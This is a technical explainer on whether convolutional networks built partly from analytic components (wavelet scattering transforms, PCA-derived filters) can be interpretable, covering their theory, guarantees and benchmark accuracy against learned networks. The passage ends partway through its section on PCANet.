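# Can networks built from analytic components be interpretable without losing capability?

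## Learned filters, specified filters and three tests of interpretability

A convolutional neural network classifies an image, sound or other signal by passing it through layers of small numerical filters. In an ordinary, learned network, an optimisation procedure fits every number in every filter to labelled examples, and no person decides beforehand what a filter should detect. Some researchers instead take part of the filters, usually those nearest the input, from mathematics. They use wavelets (short, localized oscillations with zero mean, each tuned to one scale and one direction), principal components, derivatives of the Gaussian bell curve or the Fourier transform. An analytic component is any part of a network that comes from a formula or a closed-form computation rather than gradient training. A hybrid network has analytic early layers and learned later ones.

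Analytic filters have a meaning before training starts. Designs differ in how much of that meaning the trained network retains and how much accuracy it loses in exchange.

### How a convolutional network classifies an image

A digital image is a grid of numbers. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026) describes a common format in which each pixel of a greyscale picture has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour picture consists of three such grids, for red, green and blue.

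A filter is a small array of weights. The network slides it across the image, multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath at each position, and adds up the products. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, uses the two-number filter [1, −1]. Take one row of an image in which 1 stands for white and 0 for black:

1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1

The first two pixels give 1 − 1 = 0, the next pair gives 1 − 0 = 1, and so on along the row:

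0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

The 1 marks the step from white to black and the −1 marks the step back. Flat stretches give zero. If the picture lies on its side, so that its edges run horizontally, neighbours within a row are equal and the filter returns zero everywhere, so it detects vertical edges only. (Strictly this is cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the filter first. The difference has no consequence for a network that learns its weights.)

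If the black bar moves one pixel to the right, the row becomes 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 and the output becomes 0 0 1 0 0 0 −1, which is the old output moved by one pixel. Lindeberg showed in *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* that any linear operation that treats every position alike, as this one does, must be a convolution. Even a fully learned network therefore contains one specified operation, the convolution.

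Real filters cover several grids at once. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that a filter for a colour image is a block of weights m pixels high, n pixels wide and 3 deep, and that the filter adds the products from all three colours into a single number at each position. These numbers form a map called a channel. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and each filter in the next layer extends across all 64. A filter one pixel wide and high, called a 1×1 convolution, mixes the channels at each position without using neighbouring positions.

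After the filters comes a nonlinearity, most often the rectifier, or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns the first output above into 0 1 0 0 0 0 0. The step looks trivial, but Oyallon (2017), in *Analyzing and Introducing Structures in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, gives the reason for it: a stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to one linear layer, so depth would add nothing. Many layers then apply pooling, which keeps only the maximum or the average over a window. The maximum over the whole row is 1 both before and after the bar moved, so pooling has removed the shift. Oyallon writes the complete layer as

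x(j+1) = P ρ W x(j)

where W stands for the filters, ρ for the nonlinearity and P for the pooling. Several such layers follow one another, and at the end a classifier, often a fully connected layer in which every output depends on every input, computes one score per class. The highest score is the network's answer.

The weights start as random numbers. Training runs a small batch of labelled images through the network, measures the error with a loss function, computes how the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

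new θ = old θ − α × (average gradient of the loss over the batch)

Here θ is all the weights together and α is the step size. The procedure repeats this update many thousands of times. AlexNet, the network that set off the current wave of deep learning in 2012, has about 60 million weights, which its designers fitted to roughly one million images. The loss measures only the network's answers, and, as Oyallon points out, nothing in the procedure indicates what operation an inner layer ends up performing.

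### Why specify the early layers

Networks often learn filters for which formulas already existed. Oyallon notes that wavelets frequently appear in the first layer of trained networks. *A toolbox for calculating quantitative image properties in aesthetics research* describes AlexNet's first-layer filters as responding to oriented edges, blobs of opposed colours and patterns of particular spatial frequencies, much like cells in the early visual cortex of mammals. Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021) found a closer match in *Emergence of Lie Symmetries in Functional Architectures Learned by CNNs*. They placed an extra filter before the first layer, to imitate the relay station between eye and cortex, and trained the whole network on natural images. The filter became circularly symmetric and close to a Laplacian of Gaussian, a textbook formula for a blurred second derivative. Because they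 had modelled the architecture on biological vision, the result is weaker evidence about ordinary networks. A learned filter that resembles a formula may also differ from it in ways that affect accuracy, and only a direct comparison can show whether it does.

Images also have symmetries that we can identify without data. Mallat (2016), in *Understanding Deep Convolutional Networks*, begins with translation, since a cat slightly further to the left is still a cat. Two numbers describe any shift of a flat image, so translation is a weak constraint. Small deformations constrain the problem far more, because each point u moves by its own displacement g(u), turning the image x(u) into x(u − g(u)), and there are infinitely many ways to choose g. It is hard to know how much an image can be deformed before its class changes. In Mallat's example of handwritten digits, a distortion that leaves one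 digit intact can turn another into a different digit.

The argument for building such knowledge into the network is that data is scarce. Oyallon calculates that if all we know about a function of 30 variables is that it changes gradually, approximating it to a fairly coarse tolerance takes about a billion examples, and this number grows exponentially with the number of variables. A typical image has around 100,000 variables. Learning from images therefore requires some further regularity, and if the designer builds in a symmetry, the network doesn't have to learn it from examples. Simply averaging over positions would achieve invariance to translation, but it would discard nearly all the information in the image. The scattering transform, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters, absolute values and local averages, is meant to achieve this invariance while keeping more of the information.

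Then there is proof. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Mallat shows that the rectifier and the absolute value never stretch distances:

|ρ(a) − ρ(b)| ≤ |a − b|

If neither the linear filters nor the nonlinearities increase the distance between two inputs, no cascade of them can, however deep. When the filters come from a formula, a mathematician can verify this condition on paper before seeing any data, but ordinary gradient training does not impose it. Oyallon reviews experiments in which a change too small to notice in an image altered the network's answer, and one in which the same small change altered the answers for many images.

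Dive into Deep Learning notes that the [1, −1] filter is a neat choice when the task is known to need an edge detector, but that with larger filters and successive layers it might be impossible to specify by hand what each filter should do. It therefore goes on to learn the filter from examples. Nobody has a formula for a feature as complex as a dog's ear, which is why most designs confine their analytic components to the early layers, where the work is mostly geometric.

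### Three tests

People can mean different things when they call a network interpretable, and evidence that a network is interpretable in one sense is often no evidence that it is in another.

A component is known if a person could state what its weights mean without running the network. The filter [1, −1] qualifies because it computes the difference between horizontal neighbours. A learned filter that looks like an edge detector qualifies only approximately, and only after someone has inspected it.

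A property is provable if a theorem covers the whole network, from pixels to answer. A typical example is a limit on how much the class scores can change when the image changes by a given amount. The size of the limit matters because any network made of the parts above has a finite Lipschitz constant, but a very large one guarantees nothing useful.

A decision is explained if a person can say what in the picture led to the answer and what change to the picture would have led to a different one.

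Suppose a network has the fixed filter [1, −1] as its first layer, followed by seven learned layers with 60 million weights. Its input contains the row from the example above, and its answer is "zebra". The first layer is fully known, and its output shows that white turns to black after the second pixel and back to white after the sixth. The mathematics is much less helpful for the whole network. The fixed filter can at most double the distance between two images, but if each learned layer can triple it, the combined limit is 2 × 3⁷ = 4,374, which is large enough that an invisible change to the image could overturn the answer. Nor can anyone tell from the visible edges why they counted towards a zebra and not a piano keyboard.

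A better theorem would not have explained the zebra either. A proof that no small change to the input can alter a network's answer is valuable to someone worried about tampering, but it doesn't show why the network gave that answer, and the reasons may be bad. Oyallon gives the example of medicine, where a doctor needs to know which features of a case led to the result in order to check it against their own judgement.

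Researchers have pursued interpretability in two ways. A network is interpretable by construction if its designers give its parts a known meaning before or during training, as they do with analytic components. Post-hoc methods try to explain an ordinary learned network after training. Oyallon describes one that collects the images that most strongly activate a given filter, so that a person can look for what they have in common. This method is quick and suggestive, but other work has found that arbitrary combinations of filters yield equally interesting collections, so a single filter may not be the right thing to study.

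Post-hoc methods have a large practical advantage because they apply to whichever network is most accurate, and many of them explain individual decisions directly. But their explanations are separate from the network and can be wrong about it, which is one reason the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for inherently interpretable models where the stakes are high. Design by construction avoids this problem for the parts it specifies, but not for anything learned on top of them.

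### The benchmarks and their present best scores

Much of the evidence on accuracy comes from a few public collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, 32 by 32 pixels each, in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. Each collection reserves 10,000 pictures for testing, and the error is the share of these that a network gets wrong. Wizwand's *image classification*, a list of published results, includes accuracies above 99% for both collections, so a good result on MNIST alone is rather weak evidence of a design's capability.

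ImageNet is the serious test. Its standard version, ImageNet-1k, has about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes (*LiAuto-MindViT*, 2026). Because many classes are similar, such as breeds of dog, researchers report two kinds of error. Top-1 error is the share of images whose true class is not the network's top prediction. Top-5 error is the share whose true class is not among its top five. Top-5 error is much lower, and older papers often report only that.

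Birchfield reports that the winning top-5 error in the annual ImageNet contest fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 2.25% in 2017, compared with about 5% for a trained human. The largest drop came in 2012, when AlexNet beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats that margin as central to the deep learning revolution.

*MAPS* (2026) lists top-1 accuracy for the older learned networks that still serve as reference points, and *ViT-5* (2026) reports it for a recent one. The highest score comes from a public leaderboard, OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet*.

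| Network | Training data | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | ImageNet-1k only | 56.5% | 43.5% |
| ResNet-18 (2015) | ImageNet-1k only | 69.8% | 30.2% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | ImageNet-1k only | 76.1% | 23.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base (2022) | ImageNet-1k only | 84.1% | 15.9% |
| ViT-5-L (2026) | ImageNet-1k only | 86.0% | 14.0% |
| CoCa (2022) | ImageNet-1k and large outside collections | 91.0% | 9.0% |

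Codesota's *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (2026) still ranked CoCa first in May 2026, with 91.0%. That score is a poor comparison for a small network with fixed filters, because CoCa has 2.1 billion weights and was trained on far more than ImageNet. Networks trained on ImageNet-1k alone are a fairer comparison, and their best scores are lower. ViT-5-L reaches 86.0%, and OpenCodePapers lists 86.7% for MOAT-3, a 2022 network.

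Another protocol, linear probing, freezes a network's features and trains only a linear classifier on them. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports a best linear-probing result of 89.3%. This is the natural comparison for a fixed transform with a linear classifier, except that the network learned its frozen features through industrial-scale training.

Small differences in accuracy between the top ImageNet models mean little, because the labels are faulty. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports what trained annotators found when they rechecked the validation images. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, 33.3% of the images contained objects from more than one class, and 3.8% contained no object from any of the 1,000 classes. EVA-02, the strongest model retested, scored 91.3% on the original labels after the images without a valid class were excluded.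 But on single-object images whose original label was wrong, it gave the correct answer only 36% of the time, compared with 46% for GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model that was far weaker overall. The leading classifiers have apparently learned some of the patterns in ImageNet's mislabelling. A one-point lead at 90% may therefore be an artefact of the labels, but the 20-point gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50 is far too large to be one.

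## The wavelet scattering transform: a network with no learned filters

In a scattering transform, every filter comes from a formula, and training changes only the classifier that receives the output. *Group Invariant Scattering* (Mallat, 2011) defined the transform and proved its main properties. *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks* (Bruna and Mallat, 2012) used it to classify images. Because the filters don't depend on data, the results show how well a classifier can recognize images using features derived from geometry alone.

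### Building the transform

The construction starts with a blur. Let φ be a Gaussian bump about 2^J pixels wide, where the designer chooses J. Convolving the image x with φ replaces each pixel with an average over its surroundings:

S⁰x(u) = (x ⋆ φ)(u)

Here u is a position and ⋆ is convolution. Neighbouring averages are almost equal, so the transform keeps only one in every 2^J along each side. With J = 3, the window is 8 pixels wide and a 224 by 224 pixel image shrinks to 28 by 28. Shifting the image by one pixel barely changes these averages, but the averaging also removes edges and fine textures.

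Wavelets pick up what the blur removes. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet, which is a wave under a Gaussian bump:

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^(iu·ξ) − C₂) e^(−|u|²/2σ²)

The vector ξ sets the frequency and direction of the wave, σ sets the width of the bump, and the constant C₂ makes the wavelet sum to zero. The wavelet's values are complex numbers whose real and imaginary parts are two copies of the same ripple, a quarter of a cycle apart. Stretching this formula to J scales, each twice the last, and rotating it to L directions gives a bank of J × L filters. Each filter responds to stripes of roughly one width and one direction.

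The obvious next step would be to average these responses, as before, so that they too become insensitive to small shifts. This fails, and the filter [1, −1] from the previous section shows why. Its weights sum to zero, so it is a crude wavelet. On the row with a black bar it gave

0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

and the sum of these numbers is zero, because the step into the bar cancels the step out of it. The same thing happens with any wavelet and any image: the total of a convolution equals the total of the image times the total of the filter, and the total of a wavelet is zero. Mallat notes that no further linear operation can help, since every translation-invariant linear function of the wavelet response is zero as well.

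Taking absolute values first solves the problem. The row becomes 0 1 0 0 0 1 0, and its total is 2, the number of edges. The total stays 2 wherever the bar stands inside the row. For a complex response a + ib, the corresponding operation is the modulus, √(a² + b²). It gives the strength of the stripes at a point and ignores the phase, which depends on whether the filter is centred on a light stripe or a dark one. Bruna and Mallat also give a reason for choosing the modulus. Under a mild smoothness condition, it is the only nonlinearity, apart from a constant phase factor, that commutes with deformations of the image, keeps the size of its input and never increases the distance between two inputs.

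Averaging the modulus gives the first-order coefficients, one map for each scale j₁ and direction θ₁:

S¹x(u) = (|x ⋆ ψ(j₁,θ₁)| ⋆ φ)(u)

With suitable wavelets these are equivalent to SIFT, a hand-designed image descriptor that was standard in computer vision before 2012.

The last average has again thrown something away, namely how the strength of the stripes varies inside the window. Four evenly spaced edges and four edges crowded into one corner have the same total. The transform therefore treats each modulus map as a new image and runs the same wavelets over it:

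S²x(u) = (||x ⋆ ψ(j₁,θ₁)| ⋆ ψ(j₂,θ₂)| ⋆ φ)(u)

Mallat illustrates this with two waves of nearby frequency that the first wavelet cannot separate. The modulus of their sum pulsates at the difference between their frequencies, and the second wavelet measures this pulsation. Bruna and Mallat tested the idea on a photographed texture and an artificial one with the same Fourier power spectrum, so the two had equal energy at each frequency. They measured the distance between the two in units of the texture's random variation. The distance was 1 for the first-order coefficients, which therefore could not separate the textures, and 5 for the second-order ones.

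In principle, the cascade could continue forever. To see where it could stop, Bruna and Mallat measured how much of an image's energy (the sum of its squared values) falls in each order, on average, across photographs from the Caltech-101 dataset.

| Window | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 pixels (J = 3) | 76.3% | 21.9% | 1.5% | 0.02% |
| 32 pixels (J = 5) | 44.6% | 45.3% | 8.9% | 0.6% |
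| 128 pixels (J = 7) | 0% | 73.4% | 22.0% | 3.6% |

The mean brightness had been subtracted from every image, so nothing remains at order 0 when the window is large. As the window grows, more energy moves to the higher orders, but little of it gets past the second. On handwritten digits, a third order improved classification only marginally and added a lot of computation, so the usual implementations stop at two. They also skip pairs in which the second wavelet is no wider than the first. The modulus varies more slowly than the response it came from, so these pairs contain almost no energy.

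This fixes the number of output channels for a greyscale image:

1 + JL + J(J−1)L²/2

The transform produces one blurred copy of the picture, JL first-order maps, and L² second-order maps for each of the J(J−1)/2 pairs of increasing scales. With J = 3 scales and L = 8 directions, that makes 1 + 24 + 192 = 217 outputs, or 651 for a colour picture, which has three grids. The free software package *Kymatio* computes all of them. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) uses it with the same formula to describe photographs and generated pictures.

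A person could write a caption for each of the 651 channels, such as "fine vertical stripes in the red grid, whose strength varies diagonally over several pixels", before seeing any images. No design could do better on the first of the three tests, which is whether the component is known.

### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems require the squared responses of the blur and all the wavelets to add up to one at every frequency, so that the filter bank as a whole neither adds nor loses energy. The first guarantee requires only that the sum never exceed one. The Morlet filters in Bruna and Mallat's experiments meet this weaker condition, with a sum between 0.75 and 1.

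Distances then never grow. For any two images x and y,

‖Sx − Sy‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. This follows from the argument about cascades in the previous section, because neither the filter bank nor the modulus increases distances. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most 1, whatever the depth, compared with a limit of 4,374 for the imaginary zebra network.

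Small translations hardly matter. If x_c is the image x moved by a distance c, and m is the number of orders in use, then

‖Sx_c − Sx‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ |c| / 2^J

Doubling the window halves the bound. As the window grows to infinity, the difference goes to zero, provided the wavelets satisfy a further technical condition called admissibility. Mallat proves that a constant C exists but doesn't compute it, so the formula shows how the error shrinks but not how large it is for a particular picture.

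Small deformations change the output roughly in proportion to their size. Let x_g be the deformed image x(u − g(u)) from the previous section. Then

‖Sx_g − Sx‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ (max|g| / 2^J + max|∇g| + max|∇²g|)

∇g measures how much the displacement changes from one point to the next, which is the amount of stretching, and ∇²g measures how abruptly the stretching changes. The theorem assumes admissible wavelets, an image of limited extent, a smooth displacement, and stretching of at most one half at any point. Mallat also proves that simply enlarging the image by a fraction s must change the output by at least about s‖x‖/2. This sensitivity is deliberate, since a transform that ignored deformations altogether would confuse digits such as 1 and 7.

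The simplest form of the guarantee needs a window large enough to lose most of the layout of the image. The first term in the bracket can be absorbed into the second only if 2^J is at least max|g| / max|∇g|. Enlarging a 200-pixel-wide picture by 1% about its centre moves the left and right edges by one pixel, while the stretching is 0.01 everywhere, so the window would have to be about 100 pixels wide. With an 8-pixel window, the displacement term is 0.125, over ten times the stretching term. These are worst-case bounds, and a typical picture may do much better.

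The scattering transform addresses a weakness of an older and simpler invariant, the Fourier modulus, which can change greatly when an image is stretched slightly. The Fourier transform writes an image as a sum of waves that extend over the whole picture. Moving the image changes only the phases of these waves, so their moduli are exactly invariant to translation. But if a picture has 200 fine stripes across its width, enlarging it by 1% leaves only 198 in the same width and moves the energy from frequency 200 to frequency 198. These are different waves, so two pictures that look the same to a person have almost nothing in common in this representation. With only 2 stripes, the frequency would move to 1.98 and hardly anything would change. Mallat shows that the difference grows as s|ξ|‖x‖, where s is the amount of stretching, ξ is the frequency and ‖x‖ is the norm of the image. Since the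 frequency can be arbitrarily high, no fixed constant can bound the difference.

Wavelets avoid this because a wavelet tuned to a high frequency responds to a proportionally wide band around it, so one centred on frequency 200 still responds to 198. The Fourier modulus also loses more information. Bruna and Mallat note that a single bright point and a long wave of steadily rising frequency have the same Fourier modulus.

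By the second test, the transform has theorems, but they don't cover the classifier that follows it. A linear classifier multiplies distances by a factor that depends on its learned weights, and *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small, deliberate alteration to a photograph could still change such a classifier's answer.

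### What the coefficients no longer contain

The scattering transform loses information mostly through the final averaging and by stopping after two orders, which in general cannot be undone. The modulus discards every phase, but the wavelets overlap so much that, for suitable ones, the moduli and the blurred image together still determine the original. Small errors in the moduli then cause only small errors in the reconstruction.

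Oyallon and colleagues tested how much information the transform loses by reconstructing a real 256 × 256 pixel image from its scattering coefficients. They started from random noise and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent until the coefficients matched those of the original. No theorem guarantees that this procedure recovers the original, but it settled on a stable image after about 200 steps. The reconstruction was good for windows of 4, 8 and 16 pixels (J = 2, 3 and 4). From J = 5 it visibly differed from the original, with blurred details in the wrong places, and at J = 5 and 6 several corners and borders were missing. The coefficients of the two images were still almost identical, so very different images can have nearly the same ones. At J = 7 only some textures survived, and the colours no longer matched up with one another.

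The number of coefficients may explain why the change comes where it does. The colour picture consists of 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. With eight directions and J = 4, the transform outputs 16 × 16 positions with 1,251 channels each, or 320,256 numbers, more than the picture contains. With J = 5 it outputs 8 × 8 positions with 2,043 channels each, or 130,752 numbers, fewer than the picture contains. With J = 7 it outputs only 16,812. The count doesn't prove anything by itself, since many of the numbers are redundant, but a description much smaller than the picture has to omit something. Oyallon and colleagues leave open whether further orders could restore the missing details. They kept J below 5 for classification.

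### How far fixed filters go alone

The benchmark results vary greatly across datasets. The figures below for digits and textures come from Bruna and Mallat, and those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020). The third column gives the error of the same kind of classifier without the transform.

| Collection | Classifier | Error on raw pixels | Error on scattering coefficients | Error of a rival method |
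|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Gaussian-kernel SVM | 1.4% | 0.43% | 0.53% (convolutional network) |
| CUReT textures | PCA | 17% | 0.2% | 1.53% (texture dictionary with SVM) |
| CIFAR-10 | linear | 60.5% | 27.7% | 8.8% (ResNet-20) |
| ImageNet, top-1 | linear | not reported | 73.0% | 30.2% (ResNet-18) |

The classifiers in the first two rows are nonlinear. A support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel compares a new image with selected training images, so it can draw curved boundaries between the classes. The SVM accounts for part of the success on MNIST; Zarka and colleagues got 0.8% error with a linear classifier.

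The PCA classifier in the second row is simpler. For each class, it stores the average coefficients and the main directions in which members of the class vary. It assigns a new image to the class whose stored description fits best. All of this is closed-form computation, so the system that reached 0.2% error used no gradient training. CUReT contains 61 materials photographed under varying light and from varying angles, and Bruna and Mallat had only 46 training images for each. First-order coefficients alone gave 0.5% error, and a plain Fourier spectrum gave 1%. The best averaging window for this dataset was as wide as the image. A texture has the same statistics everywhere, so there is no layout to preserve, and averaging over the whole image removes random variation.

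Built-in geometry helps most when training examples are scarce. With 300 training digits, the PCA classifier on scattering coefficients had an error rate of 4.7%, compared with 7.18% for a learned convolutional network. With 5,000 digits, the error rates were 1.03% and 1.52%. With 10,000, they were about equal, at 0.88% for scattering and 0.85% for the learned network. With more data than that, the transform kept its lead only when paired with the more flexible SVM. The learned network predates 2012, so these results don't show how the transform compares with a modern network.

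The scattering transform is much less competitive on photographs of objects. Its fixed filters help on CIFAR-10, where the transform more than halves the error compared with raw pixels. But Zarka and colleagues got a slightly lower error, 26.5%, from a learned network with a single hidden layer, and ResNet-20 made about a third as many errors. On ImageNet, the true class was missing from the top five guesses 54.1% of the time, against 10.9% for ResNet-18. The best networks trained on the same images now have a top-1 error of about 14%, as the previous section reported. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (2019) describes predefined representations in general as far less accurate than learned networks on data this complex.

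Oyallon and colleagues obtained a lower ImageNet top-1 accuracy, 17.4%, than Zarka and colleagues, whose 73.0% error corresponds to 27.0% accuracy. Both teams used J = 4 and a linear classifier. Oyallon and colleagues put a single fully connected layer directly on top of the transform. Zarka and colleagues first rescaled every channel to mean 0 and variance 1, reduced the channels to 512 with a learned 1×1 convolution, and normalized the values at each position to a fixed overall size. The 1×1 convolution can't explain the gap by adding expressive power, because a linear map followed by a linear classifier is still linear. The normalization at each position is nonlinear and might matter, for instance by evening out differences in contrast. Training schedules also differed, and neither paper tests which of these differences is responsible. The results are therefore best summarized as a range,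 with fixed filters and a nearly linear classifier reaching between 17% and 27% on ImageNet. In the comparison that Oyallon and colleagues cite, an untrained network with random filters reached 12.9%, and networks that had learned their features without labels reached between 22.3% and 34.7%.

The model with the higher figure has surprisingly many learned parameters for a network with fixed filters. Zarka and colleagues count 25.9 million, more than twice the 11.7 million in the whole ResNet-18. The 1×1 step accounts for only about 0.6 million, so nearly all the rest must be in the final classifier. The model therefore does poorly on the third test. Each class score is close to a weighted sum of quantities with known meanings, but the sum has far too many terms for anyone to read.

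The transform suits digits and textures better than objects because it deals directly with small shifts, bends and random variation. Two images of the digit 3 differ mostly in position, slant and the bending of strokes, and two photographs of the same cloth differ mostly by chance, light and viewing angle. But two photographs of chairs may differ in the number of legs, and no small deformation turns one chair into the other. Adding more geometry helps somewhat. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (Oyallon and Mallat, 2014) applied wavelets across directions as well as positions, so that the transform could also represent rotations. With an SVM, this gave 82.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, comparable to the methods of the time that learned features without labels but well below supervised networks. Bruna and Mallat had anticipated this limit in 2012, when they suggested fixing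 the first two layers of a network and learning the rest.

### Reading the coefficients directly in cosmology

Matter bends the light of distant galaxies, an effect called weak gravitational lensing, and astronomers use the resulting slight distortions to map how matter is distributed across the sky. The texture of such a map depends on a few physical quantities, including the average density of matter and how strongly it clumps. In *A new approach to observational cosmology using the scattering transform* (2020), the astrophysicists Sihao Cheng and Brice Ménard, with two colleagues, used the transform to estimate these quantities from simulated maps.

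Since the universe has no preferred place or direction, they averaged the coefficients over all positions and orientations, leaving only the dependence on scale. Eight scales give 1 coefficient of order zero, 8 of first order and 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 of second order, or 37 in total. On maps with realistic noise, these 37 numbers determined the physical quantities about as precisely as a trained convolutional network with millions of parameters, and more precisely than the power spectrum, the traditional statistic in the field.

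A cosmologist can interpret these coefficients. A first-order coefficient measures the strength of the fluctuations at one scale. Comparing a second-order coefficient with the first-order one it came from shows whether those fluctuations are spread evenly or concentrated in a few places. Bruna and Mallat's mathematics supports this interpretation. They derived from the conservation of energy that the sparser the wavelet response, the more of its energy ends up in the higher orders. If an estimate of the density of matter looks wrong, a scientist can check which scales are responsible and whether noise or the instrument could have affected them. The result is therefore explained in the sense of the third test, and it is no less precise than the learned network's. It helps that the task has a handful of numerical unknowns rather than a thousand classes of object, and that the data were simulations,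 where the true answer is known.

Other researchers use the transform as a fixed reference. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) studies how networks process textures, using scattering coefficients as the texture statistics. *Bayesian Scattering* (2026) proposes the transform as a baseline for methods that estimate the uncertainty of image predictions.

### Which filters separate classes

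The guarantees so far concern images that should stay close together, and none ensures that images of different classes end up apart. A transform that turned every image into zeros would never increase a distance, and its output would be unaffected by any shift or deformation, but it would be useless. Mallat's theorem that ideal wavelets preserve the total energy, ‖Sx‖ = ‖x‖, excludes this case, but two classes can have the same energy and still overlap.

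*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) builds on Thomas Cover, who in the 1960s counted the ways a linear classifier can divide a set of points into two groups. The more of these divisions a network makes possible, the higher its separation capacity. The paper works out how depth, width, filters, nonlinearity and pooling affect this capacity in scattering networks, including those whose filters are not wavelets. Some networks have low capacity, but high capacity is easy to achieve. Capacity depends mainly on how the frequencies that the filters let through interact with the nonlinearity.

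For signals on a ring of equally spaced samples, the paper advises against filters whose frequencies form a subgroup, meaning a set closed under addition around the ring. An example is a filter on a ring of 12 samples that passes only the frequencies 0, 3, 6 and 9. Adding any two of these, and subtracting 12 if necessary, gives one of the four. Every signal that comes through this filter repeats every 4 samples. The modulus acts on each sample separately, so it preserves the repetition, and however many more layers of this kind follow, the classifier never gets more than 4 independent numbers. The paper also recommends nonlinearities that are not polynomials. The modulus qualifies because it involves a square root.

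*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks on Low-Dimensional Datasets* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) considers data that fill only a small part of the space available to them, as photographs do in the space of all possible pixel grids. It models such data as sets made up of smooth curves, surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts. Its networks have no pooling and use a fixed power, such as squaring, as the nonlinearity, so only the filters remain to be designed. The filters should meet the data at enough frequencies, and the matrices that link the filters to the shape of the data should be well-conditioned, which means roughly that they don't squash some directions much more than others. These networks are simpler than the ones that produced the results on digits and photographs, and the theory doesn't predict an error rate for either.

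A designer can also choose filters to suit a symmetry other than translation. *Scattering Networks on Noncommutative Finite Groups* (2025) extends the scattering transform to symmetries in which the order of operations matters, such as rearrangements of a list. Swapping the first two items and then the last two gives a different result from swapping the last two first. The paper derives the wavelets from the algebra of the symmetry group and adapts them to each problem. In one example, the resulting transform classifies a set of sounds with more than 87% accuracy.

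Mallat could design his wavelets knowing only that images can shift and bend. But checking whether a filter bank meets Häberle and Bölcskei's criteria requires some knowledge of the data.

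## PCANet: filters computed from the data in closed form

Wavelets are the same for every dataset, but a designer can instead compute filters from the images in a particular dataset, using linear algebra without labels or gradient training. Chan, Jia and colleagues built a two-stage network this way in *PCANet* (2014). They meant it as a simple baseline for judging more elaborate designs, and were surprised by how well it performed.

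Their tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of data points varies most.

### From pixels to counts

For the MNIST digits, which are 28 by 28 pixels, PCANet can use 7 by 7 patches and eight filters per stage. The network cuts out the patch around every pixel, so one digit yields 784 overlapping patches and the 60,000 training digits yield about 47 million. It subtracts each patch's average from its 49 pixel values, and the resulting lists of numbers are the columns of a matrix X.

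PCA then looks for the eight filters, the columns of a matrix V, that minimize

‖X − VVᵀX‖², subject to VᵀV = I

VᵀX contains the responses of the eight filters to every patch, and VVᵀX approximately reconstructs each patch from its eight responses. The constraint makes the filters perpendicular and of length one. The solution is the eight leading eigenvectors of the 49 × 49 matrix XXᵀ. Standard software computes them directly, with no step size to tune and no random starting point.

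A patch of only two pixels, (a, b), illustrates the calculation. Subtracting the average leaves ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2), which is always a multiple of (1, −1), so only one direction remains. Whatever the images contain, the leading eigenvector is therefore the edge detector [1, −1] from the first section, scaled to length one. With 49 pixels, 48 directions remain, and the data determine which eight to keep. Subtracting the average also makes every filter sum to zero, as a wavelet does. When Chan and colleagues left this step out, accuracy fell significantly.

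The eight filters turn each digit into eight maps. The second stage repeats the procedure on these maps. It collects patches from all eight maps, subtracts the patches' averages, computes eight new filters and applies each one to every map, which makes 64 maps. The two stages together contain 2 × 8 × 49 = 784 weights.

The output stage keeps only signs. It replaces every positive number in the 64 maps with 1 and every other number with 0. Each first-stage map now has eight binary maps, so there are eight bits at every pixel, and the network reads them as an integer:

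T(u) = H(r₁(u)) + 2H(r₂(u)) + 4H(r₃(u)) + … + 128H(r₈(u))

Here r₁ to r₈ are the second-stage responses at position u, and H converts each one to 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If only the first, third and fourth responses are positive, T = 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. Each integer is a label for one combination of signs, so the numerical difference between two integers doesn't measure how similar their combinations are.

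Finally, the network divides each of the eight integer images into blocks and counts how often each of the 256 possible integers occurs in each block. With 16 non-overlapping blocks of 7 by 7 pixels, this gives 8 × 16 × 256 = 32,768 counts. Chan and colleagues let the blocks overlap by half for digits, so they had more counts. The counts don't record where in its block a pattern occurred, which gives the network some tolerance to small shifts. A linear SVM, which can draw only flat boundaries between classes, then classifies the digit from the counts.

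### What is known about the filters

No other eight linear filters reconstruct the training patches with a smaller squared error, which is a precise but narrow description of the filters. A person can also look at them. For a set of drawn rectangles, Chan and colleagues obtained filters with horizontal and vertical stripes, and when photographs filled the background, several filters became smooth, slowly varying patterns. The second-stage filters are harder to picture because they act on the first stage's maps. But there is no nonlinearity between the stages, so away from the image border, a single 13 × 13 filter applied to the image would produce each of the 64 final maps, and a person could display those 64 filters too.

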